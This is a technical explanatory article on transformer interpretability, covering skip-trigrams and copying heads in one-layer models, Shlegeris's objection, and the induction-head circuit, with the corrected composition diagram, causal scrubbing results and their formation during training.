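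Despite its name, the unembedding matrix does not undo the embedding. If it did, the model would give the highest logit to the current token, so it would continue "cat" with "cat".

The equations of every transformer include the product $W_U W_E$, which represents the direct path through the residual stream, bypassing every layer. In larger models, other parts of the model represent some of the bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps with word pairs that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

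### Path expansion and skip-trigrams

A one-layer model embeds the tokens, lets each head add its output to the stream, and unembeds the result. Read from right to left, this is a product of three factors:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Path expansion means multiplying this out, as Dong and colleagues had done for their proof:

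$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

The product had one factor for each step of the model, while the sum has one term for each route from input to output. With 12 heads there are 13 routes, the direct path and one through each head. If $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, the logit at position $i$ for a possible next token $c$ is

$$\text{logit}_i(c) = (W_U W_E)_{c,\,t_i} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)_{c,\,t_j}$$

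Leaving out positional information, the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ are the softmax of scores from a second matrix, $S^h = W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$.

Each head has two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the score for one token attending to another. The OV table gives the change in each possible next token's logit if the head attends fully to a given token.

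Elhage and colleagues described the QK and OV tables together as a list of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A ... B C". In "keep ... in mind", the source token is "keep", the destination is "in", and the output is "mind". To read off skip-trigrams, a researcher picks a source token, then finds the destinations that attend to it most strongly in the QK table and the outputs it raises most in the OV table. One head raises "nes" after "K" if "Israel" came earlier, because "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. For puzzling entries like this, the group recommended typing the fragments into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

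With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. At two tables per head, 12 heads have 60 billion entries, although the model has only about 79 million weights. Searching for the largest entries turns up interesting examples but does not summarise a head. Small entries can also be misleading, because a head may have a zero where another head already produces the effect.

Other researchers have since extended the idea of expressing weights in terms of tokens. As Loftus and colleagues explain in their course notes, Guy Dar, Mor Geva and others multiplied every kind of weight matrix in a transformer, including those in MLP layers, by the embedding matrix. After training GPT-2 further on film reviews, they translated the changes in its weights into tokens and got words that express opinions about films.

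### Copying heads and the eigenvalue test

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. When such a head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Its QK table limits this to places where the copied token would be plausible. For example, if "lambda" has appeared in a text, one head raises the logit of "lambda" after a dollar sign and a backslash, the characters that come before the Greek letter's name in the typesetting language LaTeX.

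Some heads copy words that the tokenizer has split. The name "Ralph" is usually one token when a space comes before it, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. A head at "R" can attend to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues called copying a primitive form of in-context learning, because it makes a word more likely once it has appeared. A few other heads depend mainly on position, such as one that attends to either the current token or the one before it.

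The group used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading billions of entries. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ if multiplying by $M$ only rescales it, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. In the OV table, $v$ stands for a weighted combination of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same combination. For instance, attending to plural words might raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular ones.

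A common summary of all the eigenvalues is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if they are all positive, −1 if they are all negative, and close to 0 for a random matrix. The calculation is cheap because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Researchers can therefore reorder the OV table's factors and work with a 64-by-64 matrix. By this kind of measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and reading the tables by hand gave the same impression.

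But a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to copy some tokens. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the summary gives a perfect score of 1. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1, as the top left entry shows. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and also looked at the diagonal itself and at how often attending to a token raised its logit more than any other token's. These measures gave similar results, but the group considered none of them a reliable definition of copying. In slightly larger models, for example, heads copied the gender, number or tense of nearby words without copying the words themselves.

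Intermediate scores need especially careful interpretation. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer model with two heads to output the name that appears only once in a prompt, such as "John" in "John Mary Mary". One head scored 1 and copied names. The other scored 0.55, and Adhikari found that it favored the right name mainly by lowering the wrong name's logit.

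### "Keep in bay"

The tables also revealed a kind of mistake. A head's effect on a skip-trigram is a product of two parts, one from each table. If $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the output,

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

No factor depends on $b$ and $c$ together. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" when it attends fully to "keep", and that "in" and "at" each give "keep" half their attention. The head then adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay" after either word, so it boosts the unwanted phrases "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" as much as "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay".

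Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models and thought the head was probably still worth having. They did not measure how much the errors increased the loss or check whether larger models make them. Other parts of a model may reduce the effect of these errors. For example, the direct path can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at", but it does so whether or not the text contains "keep".

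In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) study effects with a similar structure. They model one token's effect on another as a number for the pair multiplied by a vector that depends only on the token having the effect. They prove that one layer of attention without softmax can represent any sum of such effects exactly, provided the vectors have as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. For effects that depend on three or more tokens at once, they propose a modified form of attention called HyperAttention.

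Ordinary heads can, in combination, avoid errors like "keep in bay". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described small one-layer models trained on skip-trigrams with a shared source token, such as "0 ... 1 4" and "0 ... 2 5". One head cannot learn both without mistakes. When there were more of these patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads, in a way the researchers did not yet understand.

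Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained a simpler model with two heads, which learned many such patterns with no error:

1. The first head attends from the present token to itself and raises the token that would be correct if 0 had appeared. At 1 it raises 4, and at 2 it raises 5.
2. The second head attends to 0 if there is one, and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the present token and cancels the first head's output.

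Together, the two heads raise the logit for 4 after 1 only if 0 came earlier. Neither head's tables contain the skip-trigram "0 ... 1 4", because attending to 0 has no effect on the logits. The model still behaves as if it had learned that pattern, because 0 draws the second head's attention away from the current token. Trained models divide the work less cleanly than this simplified example, with each head handling some of the patterns, but the principle is the same.

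### Shlegeris's objection

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only transformers as an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram models, whose tables researchers could read from the weights without running the model. In *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, Buck Shlegeris (2023) objected that this description of the models as an ensemble is false as a mathematical claim, and credited Tao Lin and Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out the problem. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so when it attends more to one token it attends less to the others. The effect of each token therefore depends on which other tokens are present.

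His example is a language with only four texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. A model has to predict the last letter from the first three. A set of skip-trigrams gives each earlier letter a fixed number of points in favour of T over F. Write these as $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let $q$ be the points that Q itself contributes. To get all four texts right, the model needs

$$a + c + q > 0, \quad b + d + q > 0, \quad a + d + q < 0, \quad b + c + q < 0$$

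Adding the first two conditions gives $a + b + c + d + 2q > 0$, and adding the last two gives $a + b + c + d + 2q < 0$, so no choice of numbers can satisfy both. Yet a one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. The table shows how each head scores the earlier letters from Q, and what it raises if it attends to them.

| Letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: raises | Head 2: score | Head 2: raises |
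|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |

Both heads give Q itself a score of −100,000. In "ACQ", head 1 ignores A, attends to C and raises T, while head 2 attends to A and adds nothing. In "BCQ", head 1 attends to B and adds nothing, while head 2 attends to C and raises F. The scores of A and B therefore determine which head attends to C.

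Elhage and colleagues had written in a note that, technically, an attention pattern depends on all the tokens up to the present one, because softmax normalises over all their scores. They also warned that QK entries are not comparable between different destination tokens. But they did not say that this normalisation lets a one-layer model do things no set of skip-trigrams can. In a comment on Shlegeris's post, Olah said he had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised they could produce this behaviour. He compared them to proteins, which have fixed tendencies to bind to certain molecules but can still block one another. He wrote that he had not meant to claim that skip-trigrams act independently, and that he planned to add a link from the paper to the example. The corrections printed with the paper cover only an unrelated diagram.

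The equations are correct, and the tables, together with positional information, contain everything needed to calculate a one-layer model's output. But Shlegeris's example shows that a researcher cannot work out what the model does by reading the entries one at a time. Even whether the number of times a word appears matters depends on the other scores. Suppose "keep" competes for attention only with the token that marks the start of the text. If "keep" has a score of 10 and the start token 0, a single "keep" gets more than 99.9% of the attention, so a second one changes almost nothing. If "keep" has a score of 0 and the start token 5, one "keep" gets 0.7% and two get 1.3%, so the effect nearly doubles.

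### How much this matters in trained models

Shlegeris built his two heads by hand, but training can produce the same kind of competition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model with two heads, trained to give a different answer for each pair of numbers from 1 to 4. Each head learned to rank the numbers and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was usually the reverse.

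Given 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which means there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second attends to 4, which means there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. Only the answer for 3 and 4 gets support from both. The model learned to use competition, although a plain sum of skip-trigrams could also solve this task. Each number could add 1 point to every pair containing it and 1.5 to the pair of itself with itself.

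Adhikari's puzzle is weaker evidence, although Adhikari compares it to Shlegeris's argument. The model needed two heads to solve it, and with one head it gave each name about 50% probability. But Shlegeris allows skip-trigrams to depend on position, and such skip-trigrams can solve the puzzle by adding a point for each of the first two names and subtracting one for the third, which always puts the right name ahead.

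These are all artificial tasks. For models trained on ordinary text, Shlegeris could cite only an informal investigation by participants in a Redwood training programme. He said they found that these models were "somewhat but not excellently described" by bigrams and skip-trigrams. He had seen no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation helps researchers in practice.

### Whether anyone fully understands a one-layer model

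Elhage and colleagues asked whether they fully understood one-layer attention-only models, and answered that they did in the way that someone can understand a huge linear regression or a large database. They knew what every number was for and saw no remaining mystery about the algorithm, but the model contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

Shlegeris thought even this went too far. He said that understanding a parameter should mean being able to tell what it does without looking at the other parameters or the data. He imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in computer code, attends strongly to Python keywords and adds nothing. Its skip-trigrams for nouns would look the same in the tables for both kinds of text, so a researcher could miss that the keywords switch them off. He concluded that interpretability researchers should accept that how a model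 works depends on its data, and should study the two together.

Olah agreed that researchers should use the data, but he worried more about explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because he wanted to know whether models would be safe in unfamiliar situations. In Anthropic's early days, he had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic problems. He found what seemed to be a partial explanation, but it no longer held when he looked at ordinary text, where the same parts of the model mostly did other things.

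Language models can now do some of this reading, with similar limits. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small transformers without their embeddings and asked which heads copied and what language each model had learned. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had measured as copying. Claude also answered "English" every time, although one model had learned Python and another had learned Japanese written in Latin letters.

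## Two-layer models and the discovery of induction heads

A one-layer attention-only model can make a word more likely because it has already appeared, but where it does so depends only on statistics learned in training. With a second attention layer, a model can look up what followed the current token earlier in the same text. Heads in the second layer can do this because they read the output of the first layer's heads, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. Without composition, a two-layer model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

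### Three kinds of composition

A head reads from the residual stream through three matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways:

- **Q-composition:** the later head's query matrix reads what the earlier head wrote at the position that is attending.
- **K-composition:** its key matrix reads what the earlier head wrote at the positions it might attend to.
- **V-composition:** its value matrix reads what the earlier head wrote, so the later head passes on information that the earlier one had already moved.

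Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. The first two appear when the attention score is written out in full. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $h$ runs over the first-layer heads, a second-layer head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \Big(e_i + \sum_{h,k} A^h_{ik} W_{OV}^h e_k\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(e_j + \sum_{h,k} A^h_{jk} W_{OV}^h e_k\Big)$$

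With 12 heads in the first layer, each bracket has 13 parts, so the product has 169 terms. One term compares the two embeddings directly, as in a one-layer model. Another 12 use only Q-composition, 12 use only K-composition, and the other 144 use both.

V-composition appears in the expansion of the logits. When head $h_1$ supplies the values of head $h_2$, the pair contributes

$$(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$$

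This term has the same form as the term for a single head, with its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. The group often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and suggested that virtual heads might already provide that attention pattern.

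Virtual heads also outnumber ordinary ones. Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers of 40 heads, and these 1,600 heads form about 1.2 million virtual heads of two heads each. Elhage and colleagues thought large models might use virtual heads for small jobs that would waste most of an ordinary head's capacity, such as passing on whether a text is in the first or third person.

To measure how strongly two heads compose, the group multiplied the matrices involved and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For K-composition the measure is

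$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all a matrix's entries. The measure is zero if $h_1$ writes only in directions that the keys of $h_2$ ignore. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ takes its place, and for V-composition $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ does. Random matrices overlap a little too, so the group subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. A high result means that the later head can read what the earlier one wrote. It doesn't show that this improves any prediction.

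In the two-layer model the group analysed, only one kind of composition stood out. Several second-layer heads, the induction heads, formed their keys from the output of a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

### The induction circuit on "A B C A"

Take the text "A B C A", where the letters stand for any three tokens. B followed A the first time, so an induction head should make B more likely after the second A. It needs help from a head in the layer before:

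1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies the token there into a separate subspace of the residual stream. If $e_A$ is the embedding of A and $e'_A$ is the copy, position 2 now holds $e_B + e'_A$, which records both the token B and its predecessor A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from $e_A$ and its keys from the copies. Its QK circuit gives a high score where the two match. Only position 2 has A as its predecessor, so it gets a score of, say, 5, and the other positions get 0.
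3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Since $\exp(5)$ is about 148.4, position 2 receives 148.4/151.4, or 0.98.
4. The OV circuit reads the ordinary embedding at position 2, $e_B$, and raises the logit of B.

| Position | Token | Residual stream after layer 1 | Score from position 4 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $e_A$ | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | $e_B + e'_A$ | 5 | 0.980 |
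| 3 | C | $e_C + e'_B$ | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | $e_A + e'_C$ | 0 | 0.007 |

Suppose the head adds 4 to a token's logit when it attends fully to that token. B's logit then rises by 3.92. If A, B and C were the only possible tokens and were otherwise equally likely, the probability of B would rise from 33% to 96%.

The match in step 2 is one of the 12 K-composition terms. For a head that attends entirely to the previous token, that term is

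$$e_i^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

The score for attending from $i$ to $j$ therefore depends on the token at $j-1$. When that token matches the current one, the head attends to $j$ and copies the token there. If the current token has not occurred before, nothing matches, and the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

The previous-token head copies every token one position forward, whether or not the token recurs, and the induction head searches for the earlier occurrence of the current token. Explanations of the circuit sometimes wrongly attribute this search to the previous-token head. *Induction*, a university course page (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), describes the previous-token head as the one that finds where "cat" appeared before and recalls that "sat" followed.

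The circuit also shows how gradient methods, a popular way of explaining predictions, can fail. These methods estimate how much a token matters by how much a small change to it would change the output. The slope of an attention weight $w$ with respect to its own score is $w(1 - w)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.02 when it is 0.98. When the head attends almost entirely to B, a gradient method would therefore assign little importance to the first A, even though the head attends to B only because A came before it.

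Olsson and colleagues explain that the name "induction head" comes from inductive reasoning. If B followed A earlier in a text, B will probably follow A again. This rule applies to any A and B, so the model doesn't need a stored table of which tokens follow which. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". Once "Dursley" has appeared, an induction head at a later "urs" can attend to the earlier "ley" and predict it, even if the model never saw the name in training.

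### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and on where they are. In the sequence A B … A, when the second A is the current token, the key at position 2 encodes B but not the A before it, so the head can't distinguish this B from any other. A one-layer model can get around this only in special cases such as "Ralph", where a single earlier token contains both the part to match and the part to copy.

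Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this point in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their version of the task, a model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of each token. They define a model's size as $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the length of its vectors and $p is the bits of precision in each number. A one-layer model needs a size at least proportional to $n$ to solve the task on texts of $n$ tokens. A two-layer model can solve it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and only its precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of $n$.

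The proof uses a problem about two people. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob needs to know one of them. Alice can send Bob a message but doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Sanford and colleagues show that a small one-layer model would let her send less:

1. Alice and Bob write a text of $2k + 1$ symbols. Alice's bits fill every second position. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he needs and a 0 before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob needs the second, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?".
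2. At the final question mark, a model that solves the induction task outputs whatever followed the earlier one. In the example this is 0, the bit Bob needs.
3. Each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can work out her positions' share of it without knowing Bob's symbols, because in one layer that share depends only on her bits, their positions and the final question mark. She sends Bob these partial results, which take about $hmp$ bits for all the heads together.
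4. Bob adds the share from his own positions and reads off the answer. Alice's message must have contained at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ must be at least $k$ divided by some constant.

Step 3 fails with two layers. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions can contain Bob's symbol from the position before, so she can no longer calculate her share alone.

The theorem describes how a model's size must grow as texts get longer, and it does not rule out a one-layer solution for the models Anthropic trained. Twelve heads with value vectors of 64 numbers, at 16 bits per number, could carry 12,288 bits. In a text of 2,048 symbols, the longest those models could process, Alice would have only about 1,000 bits to send. The information missing from the key better explains why one-layer models don't learn induction in practice. Sanford and colleagues also cite experiments by Alberto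 Bietti and others, who found it hard to train one-layer models on the task but could train two-layer ones.

Olsson and colleagues later removed the obstacle by changing the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at B can then contain information about A without an earlier head, which makes induction possible in a single layer. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used such models to study when induction heads form in training.

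Some tasks need more than one lookup. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), by the same three theorists, describes a "k-hop" version, in which each lookup starts from the result of the one before. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last "a" leads to the "b" that followed the previous "a". A second hop from that "b" leads to the "c" that followed the previous "b".

### Evidence in the two-layer model

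Elhage and colleagues first saw the pattern in ordinary text, where the heads often attended to earlier copies of the token that came next. A head could do this without induction if it had learned which tokens usually follow which. To rule that out, the group chose tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times, so that nothing the model had learned about word order could help it. In the repeats, the heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

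Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences. Heads vary continuously on both measures, but some score far above chance.

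A second test used the weights alone. If the explanation is right, two tables with a row and a column for each token should have higher values where the row and column are the same token. In the copying table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, attending to a token should raise that token's logit. In the matching table, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$, a token should match a copy of itself. Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by how positive its eigenvalues were, as they had done for copying in one-layer models. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both tables.

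The group considered whether this was circular, since it had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition and was now examining the same matrices. But strong composition could just as easily have come with negative eigenvalues, and it implied nothing about the OV circuits. The result is therefore real evidence, although positive eigenvalues show only that a table favours identical tokens on average.

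Virtual heads needed a separate check. Each one looked unimportant in this model, but many small effects might add up. A virtual head can't simply be switched off, because it exists only in the expanded equations, so the group removed whole classes of paths at once:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern. Use these saved patterns in all the later runs.
2. Run it again without adding any head's output to the residual stream, but save what each head would have written. Every head now sees only the token embeddings, and the loss shows how well the direct path predicts alone.
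3. Run it a third time and add the outputs saved in step 2. The loss now includes paths through one head but none through two.
4. Compare this with the loss of the full model. The difference is the contribution of the virtual heads.

The virtual heads had only a small effect. Paths through a single second-layer head mattered more than paths through a single first-layer head, which is consistent with the importance of the induction heads. Because the attention patterns were kept fixed, the test did not measure the effect of Q- and K-composition. The first layer mainly helped determine where second-layer heads attended, and the fixed patterns already included that effect.

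Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later worked out the whole circuit from the weights of a still smaller model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. They trained it to read pairs of items and labels and then give the label for one of the items. Like Elhage and colleagues, they rewrote the weights in terms of tokens and positions, and they found that one block dominated each matrix. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended to the label whose copied item matched the query, and the output layer produced that label.

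In a simplified version of the model, Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes only 19 independent combinations of the weights, however large the model is. Only three grew large, one for each of those steps. When they allowed only these three to change, the model learned the task slightly faster. This is an unusually complete account of a trained circuit, but the task requires only induction, while predicting ordinary text requires more.

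### The corrected diagram

The group had described the two-layer model as very simple. According to its published diagram, the only significant composition was K-composition with the previous-token head, and most heads were not involved in it. After publication, the group found a mistake in the code that produced the diagram.

To save time, the code reordered a product of matrices before calculating its size. Reordering is safe for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, if

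$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

then $AB$ contains only zeros and has a norm of 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has a norm of 1. For K-composition, the code had moved the later head's query matrix from one end of the product to the other. As Olah explained in the correction, this accidentally measured how far a head's query is built from the same subspace that the earlier head wrote to. An induction head compares those two things, so the mistaken measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out other composition.

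The corrected diagram shows the same strong link between the induction heads and the previous-token head, but more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already written that induction heads in other models can match on more than one preceding token. The correction doesn't change the basic circuit, but it weakens the claim that this model contained little else. It doesn't affect the finding about virtual heads, which came from running the model.

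### A second mechanism in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work differently. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so heads can copy positions as well as tokens. On "A B C A", this "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism works as follows:

1. At the second A, a head in an earlier layer attends to the first A and copies its position, 1, into the stream at position 4.
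2. The induction head's query matrix reads this and shifts it by one, so the query now asks for position 2.
3. The key at position 2 contains its own position, so it matches, and the OV circuit copies B as before.

The shift in step 2 can be a rotation, because position vectors are often built from sine waves, either by design or through training. Suppose position $p$ has the coordinates $(\cos 30p°, \sin 30p°)$. Position 1 is (0.87, 0.50), and rotating it by 30 degrees gives (0.50, 0.87), which is position 2. The same rotation matrix moves any position forward by one.

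This version relies on Q-composition, because the earlier head changes the query rather than the keys. Anthropic's models kept positional information out of the residual stream, so they could not use this mechanism. The two mechanisms produce the same behaviour on repeated random tokens, so a high prefix-matching score shows that a head does induction but not which mechanism it uses.

### Replications at Redwood and on public models

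Olsson and colleagues published two replications with their paper. Adam Scherlis reported that two-layer attention-only models at Redwood Research reliably formed induction heads, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The previous-token head copied tokens into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix translated them back, as the theory predicts.

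To test how well the theory describes where the heads attend, Redwood replaced a head's real attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of its contribution survived:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 100% means the idealised pattern works as well as the real one, and 0% means it is no better than removing the head. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token scored 99%. Making the induction head attend only to the first token and to exact matches of the form "A B ... A" scored about 65%. Letting it also match on two tokens, as in "A B C ... A B", added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

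Tom Lieberum found candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He gave the models the Harry Potter paragraph twice in a row. In one head of the largest GPT-2 and one of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. In a separate experiment on artificial data, a model learned induction easily with texts only four tokens long. Lieberum showed that the behaviour occurs in full-sized models from outside Anthropic, but he did not test which mechanism produces it.

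### Causal scrubbing

In December 2022 Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a stricter test of explanations of a model's behaviour. Such an explanation implies that some of the model's activations don't matter for that behaviour. Researchers replace those activations with ones from an unrelated text and check whether the model performs as well as before. If it does worse, the explanation has left out something the model uses.

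In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. The team used only texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. Redwood judged each explanation by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

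The simple explanation makes three claims: an induction head's queries come only from the token embeddings, its keys come only from the previous-token head, and its values come only from the token embeddings. Redwood tested each claim separately and then all of them together, and added detail in stages:

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
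| Adds the usual effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds heads that attend to copies of the present token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple explanation did worst on queries. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way. The induction heads had adapted to the changed version. Three first-layer heads were harder to describe because they attended to every copy of the current token in the text. At "Democratic", for example, one attended to all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". Identical tokens have nearly identical vectors in the first layer, so the head's output is almost the same as if it had attended only to the current token. Once the team allowed for this,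 the explanation of the queries recovered 97%.

The previous-token head also had exceptions. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the apostrophe in two, and the head at "ve" skipped both pieces and attended to "I". It also behaved differently at full stops, at the word "to" and just after "a" or "an". Redwood got a slightly higher score, 91%, from a version that ran this head and the three others unchanged, but liked it less because it involved fewer claims about what the heads do.

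In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three. For the simple explanation, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. An induction head needs the right query, key and value at once, so moderate errors in each compound into a large one. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean the explanation is two-thirds wrong. Redwood was not surprised by the low score, and when it asked some Anthropic researchers to guess the result in advance, their answers were roughly right.

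Scherlis's idealised patterns did better because they tested something narrower. They replaced the attention pattern itself, so it did not matter how the head had computed it. Causal scrubbing tested where the head gets the information to compute the pattern, and the textbook circuit leaves out some of those sources. Both tests and the corrected diagram suggest that induction heads use more of the recent text than a single preceding token. Saanum (2025) also reports that some heads use the tokens before the match, which helps them attend to successors that will recur.

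The same division of labour appears in a much larger model. In 2026 Anthropic reported induction heads in all parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers could match on something more abstract than a token. In a poem, one of them attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound of "gleam" with that of "dream", which was stored at the line break. Its OV circuit then copied the line break, as in a literal induction head.

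## March 2022: the sudden change in training when induction heads form

Elhage and colleagues had explained induction heads by reading the weights of a two-layer model. Nobody could yet do this for a large model with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. They followed models through training, changed the design of some and removed heads from others. They gave six arguments that induction heads produce most in-context learning. Two concern the point in training when the heads form, and the other four concern what the heads do in a trained model.

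### Models and measurements

The study's 34 models were the twelve small ones, their twelve books-only counterparts, the six larger ones and four with a modified attention mechanism. The small models each trained on about 10 billion tokens. The group trained every model only once, so it could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

To compare heads across all these models, the group relied on its behavioural definition of an induction head, which uses a random sequence of tokens that the model reads twice. If the sequence has $n$ tokens and $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the prefix-matching score is

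$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

In "A B C A B C", the head should attend from position 4 to position 2, from 5 to 3 and from 6 to 4. If its attention weights there are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is their average, 0.8. A second score measures copying. In the small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with measures calculated from the model's weights alone.

The two largest models also had a few heads that matched prefixes but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. These do not count as induction heads, and the group could not explain them. Induction heads formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the two largest models.

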